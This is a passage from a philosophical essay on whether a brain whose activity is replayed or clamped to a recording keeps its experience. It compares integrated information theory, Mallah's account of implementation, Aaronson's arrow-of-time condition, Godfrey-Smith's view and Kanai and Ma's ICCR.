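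That shows that the brain and the clamp together have lost their alternatives, but it doesn't show that the brain alone has. If a child rides a bicycle with stabilisers that never touch the ground, the bicycle with its stabilisers can't fall over, but the child is still balancing it, even though the stabilisers would have taken over if she had leaned too far.

Klein's dispositional theory supports this answer, since it holds that a glass packed in straw is still fragile. The five neurons have the same channels and synapses whether the amplifier is on or off. Neuron *c* is still disposed to stay silent if it receives only one signal, and the clamp would only hide this disposition.

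No published reply to the simulation itself seems to have appeared by October 2026, but Kanai and Ma's answer to Olympia fits the case well. They say that a part belongs to a system's present causal structure only if it helps to produce the system's current state. Their example is a register that a small machine reads and rewrites at every step. Changing the register's value would alter what happened later, and its actual value already contributes to what happens now. The neurons meet this condition. The idle clamp fails it because, although it receives information from the neurons by constantly measuring their voltage, it contributes nothing to their next state during a green light.

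Kanai and Ma identify causal structure by how a system responds to interventions. If someone tries to silence *a* while the clamp is on, the clamp restores the recorded voltage and the other neurons carry on unchanged, so *a* appears to have no influence on them. The test shows that the brain's structure is intact only if the clamp is switched off, which means deciding beforehand that the clamp is not part of the system. Their rule about idle parts gives a reason for that decision, but they wrote it to stop idle machinery from adding alternatives to a system, and here the idle machinery removes them.

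Building the clamp into the neurons makes the problem worse. Suppose that engineers could put the correcting mechanism in each neuron's membrane, as a protein that stores the recording and acts only when the voltage departs from it. During a green light, these proteins would do nothing, as the external clamp did. But the neurons themselves would no longer be disposed to respond to red. Someone who relies on dispositions must then say that the idle mechanism changes the computation when it is part of the neuron but not when it is outside, and it is hard to believe that an experience could depend on where an unused device is.

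Gidon and colleagues say that no one can erase natural counterfactuals without altering the brain's physical structure or dynamics. That is true of what the brain's material would do by itself. But if we consider the brain and its instruments together, an armed clamp can stop a neuron from responding electrically to a change in temperature, just as it can stop the neuron from responding to red. Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the system when they discuss computation but leave it out when they discuss natural counterfactuals. If neurons keep their natural dispositions while clamped, a functionalist can say that they keep their computational dispositions too.

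### What remains of the argument

A functionalist who relies on active causation doesn't need to settle where the system ends. When the light is green, *a* and *b* help make *c* fire because their signals open channels in its membrane. This happens whether the amplifier is on or off. If the experience depends on these influences, it is the same in both cases, and there is no paradox. In the feedforward replay, the neurons no longer influence one another's firing, so this functionalist has a clear reason to expect no experience. A feedback replay without a light is like the computing brain, except that stored currents replace the signals from the eyes.

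Gidon and colleagues effectively grant what this functionalist needs when they say that cause and effect between the neurons continues undisturbed during Nothing type II. They note that this relies on a mechanistic account of causation, in which causes work through physical processes. They contrast that account with David Lewis's, which explains causation in terms of counterfactuals. On a simple version of Lewis's account, *a* and *b* don't cause *c* to fire when the clamp is on, because *c* would have fired without them.

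The simple version gives the wrong result in everyday cases. A goalkeeper who catches a shot has stopped the ball, even if a defender on the line behind her would have blocked it. So active causation can remain when alternatives are lost, and someone can hold, without adopting an unusual view of causes, that it remains when a clamp is armed.

A functionalist who gives this reply can no longer require the correct response to every possible input, since the armed clamp prevents most of those responses. Rocks and recordings must instead be excluded by the pattern of influence among their parts. The 2025 paper's argument is therefore much stronger against Chalmers, who thinks that unused alternatives matter, than against Barnes, who already required active causes. But it doesn't refute Chalmers, who could accept that arming the clamp changes the experience, just as he accepted that removing unused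 branches from Bishop's robot might change it.

He would then have to say by how much. Gidon and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the proportion of available states that the recorded run uses, so the experience might be severely reduced or might disappear. For a human brain looking at a green light, that proportion would be tiny. An eraser could also remove a single alternative, such as the response to a shade of violet that nobody is going to show. If every unused response mattered a little, a person's present experience would change with limits on what she could have seen in situations that never arose.

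The simulation is weaker evidence than it appears from its graphs. A device that corrects departures from a recording will, by definition, inject nothing when there are none, so showing this doesn't require simulating neurons. The simulation also doesn't measure the loss of computation, which Gidon and colleagues infer from the fact that a different light would no longer produce different activity. The link to consciousness comes from the opening hypothesis, not from the behavior of the five simulated neurons.

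Like the second block between the idle gears of Olympia, Maudlin's machine, the armed clamp rules out alternatives without changing what happens. The simulation improves on Olympia in one respect. Critics could reply that Olympia had never been running the program, because its working parts were a hose and an armature, but the five neurons compute in the ordinary way before anyone adds the clamp and continue to excite one another afterwards. The simulation also shows the difference between overwriting a neuron and correcting it, a distinction the 2022 paper had blurred.

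A perfectly idle clamp may be possible only in a simulation. The simulation's input nodes fire at random times, so the clamp stays idle only if the second green light produces the same random series as the first. A computer can repeat that series exactly, but a living brain can't repeat its noise. Gidon and colleagues accept that a replay in living tissue would have to cancel the new noise and put back the recorded noise. The clamp would then inject small currents all the time. This constant activity would give a computational functionalist only a weak defence against the paradox, because functionalists normally hold that a suitable simulation, where the clamp can stay idle, could have the same experiences as the brain.

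## Accounts of what a replay lacks, 2004 to 2026

An idle clamp removes a network's alternatives but leaves its neurons acting on one another as before. Anyone explaining what a replay lacks therefore has to decide whether what matters is the alternatives, the neurons' effects on one another, or the material itself. Five proposals since 2004 differ on this. Four earlier cases help to compare them: a plain replay, Maudlin's Olympia, a lookup table of whole states, and the armed clamp.

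### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has been developing integrated information theory since 2004. A review, *Integrated information theory* (2026), traces it to the hypothesis that every experience is a unified whole and also one of a vast range of possible experiences. The second part of the hypothesis explains why the theory gives weight to states that the system could have been in but was not. A state is informative only by comparison with those alternatives.

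Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which appeared in a journal the following year. They list properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and infer what a physical system must be like to have those properties. They hold that to exist physically is to be able to affect things and be affected by them, and that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within a system.

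Their calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities. For each possible state, the table gives the probability of every next state if someone put the system into that state. Suppose a system has two elements, A and B, and each copies the other's last value. If both start at 1, both stay at 1, and the recording of this run is 11, 11, 11.

| Present state | Next state, intact pair | Next state, recording overwrites A | Next state, recording overwrites both |
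|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The system only ever uses the bottom row, which is the same in all three cases.

Let p be the probability of the next state given the present one, and q its average probability over all four possible present states. The information that the present state specifies about the next is p × log<sub>2</sub>(p/q), measured in ibits. In the intact pair, 11 always follows 11 and never follows the other three states, so p is 1, q is 1/4, and the result is 2 ibits. When the recording overwrites both elements, 11 follows whatever the present state is, so q is also 1 and the result is zero. Calculating backwards, from the present state to its cause, gives the same two figures.

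The information must also belong to the pair as a whole. To test this, we cut connections by replacing them with random noise and see how much less probable the next state becomes. In the intact pair, cutting one connection halves the probability of 11, a loss of 1 ibit, and cutting both loses 2 ibits. The theory compares cuts by their loss per connection, so these two tie. It breaks ties by choosing the larger loss, so the pair has 2 ibits of integrated information. If each element copied itself, cutting the pair in half would lose nothing and the integrated information would be zero.

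Overwriting A alone also reduces the pair's integrated information to zero. B still copies A but no longer affects it, so noise on the connection from B to A changes nothing. On this theory, parts belong to one system only if they affect one another.

If both elements of the intact pair are at 0, like two silent neurons, the result is again 2 ibits, because 00 follows only from 00. A silent pair that could have responded has more integrated information than an active pair driven by a recording. The theory measures the amount of consciousness by a further total, Φ. Gidon and colleagues similarly say that a brain's Φ could be high even if every neuron were silent, as long as the neurons kept their causal powers.

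### What a system is and what it does

Gidon and colleagues explain the result by saying that integrated information theory is about what a system is, while functionalism is about what it does. Which events caused which during a run is a separate matter that has less bearing on Φ. They therefore think the armed clamp would sharply reduce Φ even while the neurons were making one another fire. Someone who accepts the theory can call this a prediction, although a functionalist sees it as a paradox.

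The main objection is that, on this theory, a device that does nothing would diminish or end an experience. Cutting the synapse in Maudlin's example raises the same problem, because it changes the transition table without changing any neuron's firing. The theory's defenders have to reject his claim that experience supervenes on activity at the time. They can reply that the cut changes what the brain is, but this restates their position without making it easier to believe.

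The conclusion about the clamp is also less secure than the one about the plain replay. Albantakis and colleagues hold everything outside a candidate system fixed in its present state, as a background condition. If the clamp's present state is "switched on with a recording loaded", every row of the table leads to the recorded state. But we could equally describe its state as "injecting no current". With the current fixed at zero, the neurons make all their usual transitions and their integrated information is intact.

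Gidon and colleagues point out that the clamp works much faster than neurons do, so it can measure and correct a neuron within what counts as one step for the network. On a finer timescale, measuring and correcting would be separate steps, and the injected current would have a state of its own. Under integrated information theory, the correct timescale is the one at which integrated information is greatest. Someone would have to calculate that scale for a clamped brain, and might find that the clamp does no harm.

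Olympia probably has little integrated information, because most of its influences run one way, from each trough to its own frozen copy of Klara. Cutting the machine at these points would lose very little. But the idle copies are physical parts with causal powers, so jamming their gears could alter any experience Olympia had. Maudlin thinks this is impossible, but his reason is not part of integrated information theory.

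A lookup table with four rows, one for each state of A and B, would reproduce the behaviour of the intact pair exactly. If A and B were the only elements, the pair would have 2 ibits whether they copied each other directly or a machine looked up their next values. To distinguish the two systems, we also have to count as elements the parts that find the row and write the answer.

Including the hardware matters even more for simulations. Kanai and Ma describe a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that, under integrated information theory, an ordinary computer can simulate another system perfectly without having the same experience, because experience depends on the causal structure of the computer's own components. Those components are much the same whether the computer calculates a simulated brain's states or loads them from a disk, so the theory gives no reason to expect the simulated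 person's experience in either case. If experience is a structure of causes and effects, the theory explains why overwriting living neurons would remove it, but not why computing a simulation would be more likely to produce experience than replaying one.

### Mallah's definition of a run

In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* (2014), the medical physicist Jacques Mallah tried to say exactly when a physical system carries out a computation. His earlier paper, *The Many Computations Interpretation*, suggested that a damaged brain could run a smaller program. Mallah's 2014 account, like Chalmers's, requires a mapping from physical states to computational states under which every mapped state would lead to the right next state. He defines a run as a pass through the right sequence of states "while implementing the computation". A replay goes through the sequence without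 implementing the computation, so it isn't a run.

That only restates the difference, and most of the paper is about what other conditions a mapping must satisfy. Chalmers had required each part of a state to have its own region of space, but a system whose parts all kept records of one another could meet that condition. In Mallah's more everyday example, someone puts weights in separate places on a weighing scale, each twice as heavy as the last, so the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are there. An observer can treat the places as the digits of a binary number and label every pointer position "prime" or "not prime" accordingly. The observer can also choose, for each place, whether a weight stands for 1 or 0, and can therefore interpret even an empty scale as having computed that seventeen is prime.

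To block such mappings, Mallah requires that the physical state standing for one part not reveal the other parts' values at that moment. It also must not reveal more about the earlier values that determined the part's value than that value itself does. The pointer fails because it reveals every weight, and the clock and dial fail because their reading reveals the entire state. The ring of five cells passes. A cell that holds 1 shows that exactly one of its neighbours held 1 a step earlier, but not which.

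These conditions still allow the large lookup table for the ring. Its five cells are separate, the state of one doesn't reveal the states of the others, and each of the 32 patterns leads to the right successor. The row that the machine looks up does reveal the whole pattern, but it isn't one of the parts that the mapping uses. The definition applies to the cells at each step and doesn't specify how the machine gets from one step to the next. A table of remarks like Block's would not implement a brain, because it has no separate parts to stand for the neurons.

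### The straightjacket and the shrinking brain

Mallah accepts that idle machinery can matter to consciousness. He adds that it is never wholly inactive, since its parts still obey the equation relating force and acceleration when the forces on them cancel out. This is true, but a rusted chain and a rock obey the equation too, so obeying it can't be what makes Klara's idle copies relevant to an experience such as a toothache.

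Mallah's treatment of the armed clamp is much better. Eleven years before Gidon and colleagues published their simulation, he described a computer in a "straightjacket". The straightjacket is an external monitor that, like the clamp, would correct any departure from a set sequence but never has to. Mallah leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats its actions as a fixed series of inputs that happen to change nothing. The rest is an ordinary computer running normally, which is presumably conscious if it would have been conscious without the monitor.

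This also deals with the correcting proteins that engineers might build into a neuron's membrane, because we can treat their corrections as inputs wherever the proteins are. The same method doesn't work for a plain replay. If we treat the loaded frames as inputs, they determine everything without any contribution from the cells' own transitions.

One might object that Mallah ignores idle machinery that removes alternatives but includes idle machinery that supplies them. He can reply that a system implements a computation if at least one mapping works. If we leave out the monitor, we still have a working computer, but if we leave out the copies of Klara, we have only a hose on a moving arm. We can also leave out the loose metal between Klara's gears, since it touches nothing, and Olympia then keeps its program. Maudlin's rusted chains are harder to leave out, because the machine needs sound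 chains to start the copies. His argument by subtraction therefore still works against Mallah, even if his argument by addition doesn't.

To soften this result, Mallah suggests that a machine can lose some alternatives and still run a "closely related" computation with the same consciousness. His example is a computer that works normally for some inputs but blows a fuse for others. He contrasts it with a row of switches that already happen to show the right answer to a problem. If the problem had been different, a man called Bob could have come by and set the switches correctly, but he never comes. The switches compute nothing, because one could add someone like Bob to the description of any row of switches.

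Many of the difficult cases lie between these two. Olympia's armature with pressure plates, like the computer with the fuse, stops if the water is wrong. But its builder fixed its successful moves in advance, as with the switches. Without a measure of how closely two computations are related, we can't tell which comparison is right.

Mallah also answers Bishop's argument about gradually turning a robot into clockwork. In Mallah's thought experiment, a brain is removed piece by piece while, by extreme luck, the right signals keep arriving at the cut edges. The remaining part behaves exactly as it would have in the whole brain, so it can never register a change. But eventually the areas responsible for colour vision are gone, and finally too little is left for any thought. The person's experience must therefore have become partial along the way without their noticing. If parts that only produce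 fixed outputs contribute no experience, replacing neurons with them could have the same effect as removing the neurons.

This shows that a functionalist can consistently say that experience shrinks as a replay takes over. It doesn't show that fixed-output parts contribute nothing, which is the claim Bishop disputes. Taking this position also means giving up the usual argument for conscious silicon brains, which relies on the same assumption that people would notice a change. Mallah accepts that loss for computationalists. To explain why implementation should matter to experience at all, he appeals to the intuition that if-then relationships and feedback loops are the kind of thing consciousness needs. He makes the difference between a run and a replay more exact, but offers only that intuition to connect the difference with experience.

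### Aaronson's arrow of time

The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson made a quite different suggestion the same year. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk he published on his blog, he asked what would follow if a conscious system had to "participate fully in the Arrow of Time". As part of its normal operation, the system would have to keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that nobody could undo. He proposed this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for consciousness, and said he was exploring the idea without being convinced of it.

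One puzzle behind Aaronson's suggestion is about a quantum computer that simulates someone's brain and then runs every operation backwards, returning exactly to its starting point. Does the person have the same experience again in reverse, or was there never an experience, since the whole procedure amounts to doing nothing? Aaronson's condition implies that there was no experience, because nothing irreversible happened.

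Irreversibility alone doesn't separate computing from replaying, although a recording seems less tied to the direction of time. An ordinary replay is irreversible too, because the computer overwrites each frame when it loads the next. Computing the ring also loses information, since 00100 and 11011 both lead to 01010. An engineer could make either process reversible by saving what it would otherwise erase.

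The stricter part of the condition is that a system must not have what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". A system has one if an outside observer could obtain, without destroying the system, a large-scale description that predicts its behaviour extremely well and treats any quantum effects as ordinary random noise. Computers have such a layer, and he thinks it is an open question whether brains do. The ring can be described by five digits and a rule, and the replay by five digits and a list, so both fail the condition. A normal lookup table also fails, as does Olympia, with its full and empty troughs. The network in Gidon and colleagues' simulation fails whether or not the clamp is armed.

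Aaronson's condition may make a difference in living tissue. If microscopic fluctuations affect when neurons fire, a brain keeps turning them into large-scale events. A replay in living tissue would require a clamp that cancelled new fluctuations, and this would prevent the brain from amplifying them. The condition would also remove the paradox of the armed clamp, because the clamp can be completely idle only in a simulation, which under this condition would have no experience anyway.

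Aaronson thinks that a conscious system might be impossible to copy, because an observer might have to damage it to obtain the details that determine its behaviour. If so, nobody could make a complete recording of a conscious run, and the simulations that a computer can replay perfectly were never conscious.

The suggestion still faces the problem of unused alternatives. A reader of the blog imagined a quantum computer whose escaping photons meet a mirror. If the mirror reflects them back, everything remains reversible, but if someone moves the mirror, the photons never return. Aaronson was inclined to say that the computer would not be conscious even when the photons escaped, because the arrangement could have restored the original state. On that view, an unused mirror matters in much the same way as an unused clamp. Aaronson also accepts that one might have to look billions of years ahead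 to be certain that a process was irreversible.

Aaronson says he has no convincing independent argument for the condition. It is attractive because it resolves many puzzles at once. For a simulation on an ordinary computer, however, it does so by ruling out experience in both the computed run and the replay, so it identifies nothing that computing adds.

### Godfrey-Smith and the physical process

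A more familiar reason for doubting both kinds of simulation is that the brain's physical activity matters in itself. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, questions the idea of a "perfect" simulation of a brain, because a copy can only be more or less similar to the original. If one process in the copy takes a millisecond longer, or two processes are slightly out of step, the copy works a little differently. He thinks the experience may differ too, even if nobody could detect the difference by comparing two events. We have no reason to assume that small physical differences don't affect experience.

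Godfrey-Smith objects that functionalists tend to ignore time, whereas timing matters a great deal in a brain. This conflicts with Maudlin's remark that a computer performs the same computation however slowly its clock runs. Godfrey-Smith draws on Bruno van Swinderen's work on fly brains. In van Swinderen's picture, neurons send impulses to particular targets, and slower electrical rhythms run across large areas. The rhythms make impulses more or less likely, and the impulses affect the rhythms. If a neuron fires slightly later, it may take part in a different group's activity.

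Godfrey-Smith says he would bet on something like this as the basis of experience. If so, a computer could not produce the experience by rapidly writing values to memory addresses that stand for points in the brain. It would need another version of the process itself, with the right relations among its parts. The computed run and the replay both write values to addresses, and differ only in where the values come from. On this view, neither produces the experience, and Olympia and the lookup table don't either.

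Replaying activity into a living brain is a harder case for Godfrey-Smith than for a functionalist, because the clamped neurons are still made of the right material and ions still cross their membranes. If the pattern of physical activity is enough, the experience might survive. If the rhythms and impulses have to influence each other, a replay that overwrites every neuron would probably end it. Godfrey-Smith doesn't discuss replays, but he requires the right relations among the parts, which favours the view that the experience would end. A clamp that was ready to act but injected nothing would change neither the material nor the relations, so the experience should continue.

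This account has the least trouble with idle machinery of those considered here, because it can keep Maudlin's supervenience thesis. But it doesn't specify which physical details matter, or why, a complaint Kanai and Ma make about biological theories generally. If a rhythm matters because of what it causes, another material might be able to have the same effects; otherwise, proponents should explain why it matters. Van Swinderen's picture offers a definite candidate for the details that matter, and it explains why a digital simulation might lack experience, but it doesn't explain why a replay would lack experience if a computed run had it.

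### Intrinsic Causal-Computational Realization

In June 2026, Kanai and Ma proposed a stricter account of when two systems have the same organisation. They call the relation Intrinsic Causal-Computational Realization, or ICCR. In earlier work they had identified a system's states by the outputs that would follow from every possible series of inputs. Under that definition, a complete lookup table was equivalent to the system it imitates. They now also consider how each internal part would respond if someone interfered with the others.

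They start with a partition, which sorts a system's many physical states into groups, each of which counts as one computational state. In a circuit, for example, every voltage above a certain level might count as 1. For a partition to be intrinsic, it must meet five conditions:

1. Physical processes inside the system bring about the moves from one group to another.
2. Interfering with the system changes those moves, and what one can measure, in a regular way.
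3. Renaming the variables leaves the structure unchanged.
4. The groups differ in their causal roles, not in meanings that an observer gives them.
5. The present group, any input and any interference together determine the next group.

One system realises another's organisation if their intrinsic partitions match. Every state, input, intervention and measurable variable in one must have a counterpart in the other, and corresponding interventions must have corresponding results.

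A replay of the ring fails because flipping a cell changes nothing afterwards. The disk's position does determine the next frame, but a system that includes the disk still only moves along a list, and nothing in it matches the ring's response to the flip.

Kanai and Ma illustrate the account with two variables, x and y, and an input. At each step, x takes y's value, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and the input is 1. With the input at 0, this is the pair of elements that copy each other. A machine with a lasting register for each variable meets the account's requirement, since an experimenter can hold y at 0 by clamping one register. An "unfolded" machine, which uses a new pair of components for every step, can produce the same outputs but fails, because the experimenter would have to clamp a different component each time. A table of outputs fails because it may contain nothing that corresponds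 to y.

Kanai and Ma don't discuss a table of whole states like the one for the ring, but their account suggests an answer. If experimenters may interfere only with the cells, the table passes, since it responds correctly to every pattern. But Kanai and Ma also allow lesions. In the ordinary ring, one could cut the connection from cell one to cell two, so that cell two always treats cell one as 0. The table has no such connection, so imitating the cut would require changing the second digit in 16 of its 32 rows. This difference gives functionalists a principled reason, which Mallah's definition didn't provide, to accept small tables inside each cell but reject one large table for the whole system.

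The central theorem is that two systems related by ICCR have the same experience if experience depends on intrinsic causal organisation. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to believe that experience does depend on intrinsic causal organisation. One system can also have several intrinsic partitions, so a computer might have one structure at the level of its transistors and another at the level of the simulated brain. Kanai and Ma leave open which level matters, and they don't rule out experience at more than one.

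A second theorem covers systems that match only approximately. If small changes in organisation can make only small changes in experience, then a difference of less than ε in organisation makes a difference of less than Lε in experience, where L is a constant. This would help with Bishop's robot, because deleting one unused branch might then have only a tiny effect on its experience. But the result depends on how we measure the distance between two organisations, and ICCR doesn't settle on a measure. ICCR gives the fullest description of the organisation that a replay lacks, but it doesn't explain why experience should need that organisation.

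### Idle machines and idle neurons

To exclude Olympia's copies of Klara, Kanai and Ma require the parts that would carry out the alternatives to be "load-bearing", meaning that they also help to produce the present state. They say that idle parts fail the second and third conditions for an intrinsic partition. That is doubtful. If someone fills the trough T2 and the chain is sound, a copy of Klara starts up in a perfectly regular way. Renaming the variables doesn't change this. The requirement that parts be load-bearing seems to be an additional one. (Kanai and Ma also call the armature the idle part, although in Maudlin's machine it does all the work.)

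A normal brain may not satisfy this requirement, though it is reasonable and Maudlin made much the same demand. In the network of five simulated neurons, a red light makes only *b* fire. Removing *c* at that moment wouldn't change *b*'s firing, just as removing a copy of Klara wouldn't change the armature's movement. But *c* is part of the network's response to green. If silent neurons don't count, a brain loses many of its alternatives whenever it isn't using them, and no longer has the organisation that a simulation is supposed to match.

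Kanai and Ma could answer that *c* isn't idle, because the signal from *b* raises its voltage, though not enough to make it fire. Its failure to fire is therefore partly a result of what the network is doing. A frozen copy of Klara, by contrast, receives nothing until a float moves.

This answer covers silent neurons that receive signals, but some may receive no signals during a brief experience. An engineer could also modify Olympia so that each copy of Klara kept running and repeatedly checked its float without affecting the armature. The copy's internal state would then depend on present activity as much as *c*'s voltage does. Excluding the copy because it does not affect the armature would also exclude *c*, which does not affect the other neurons while it stays silent.

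Kanai and Ma could count any part that affects the others at some point during a longer period. Neuron *c* would qualify once someone showed the network a green light. But a copy of Klara would also qualify the first time a trough held something unexpected. Kanai and Ma would need to say how long the period is and why what a part does at another time should make a difference to an experience now.
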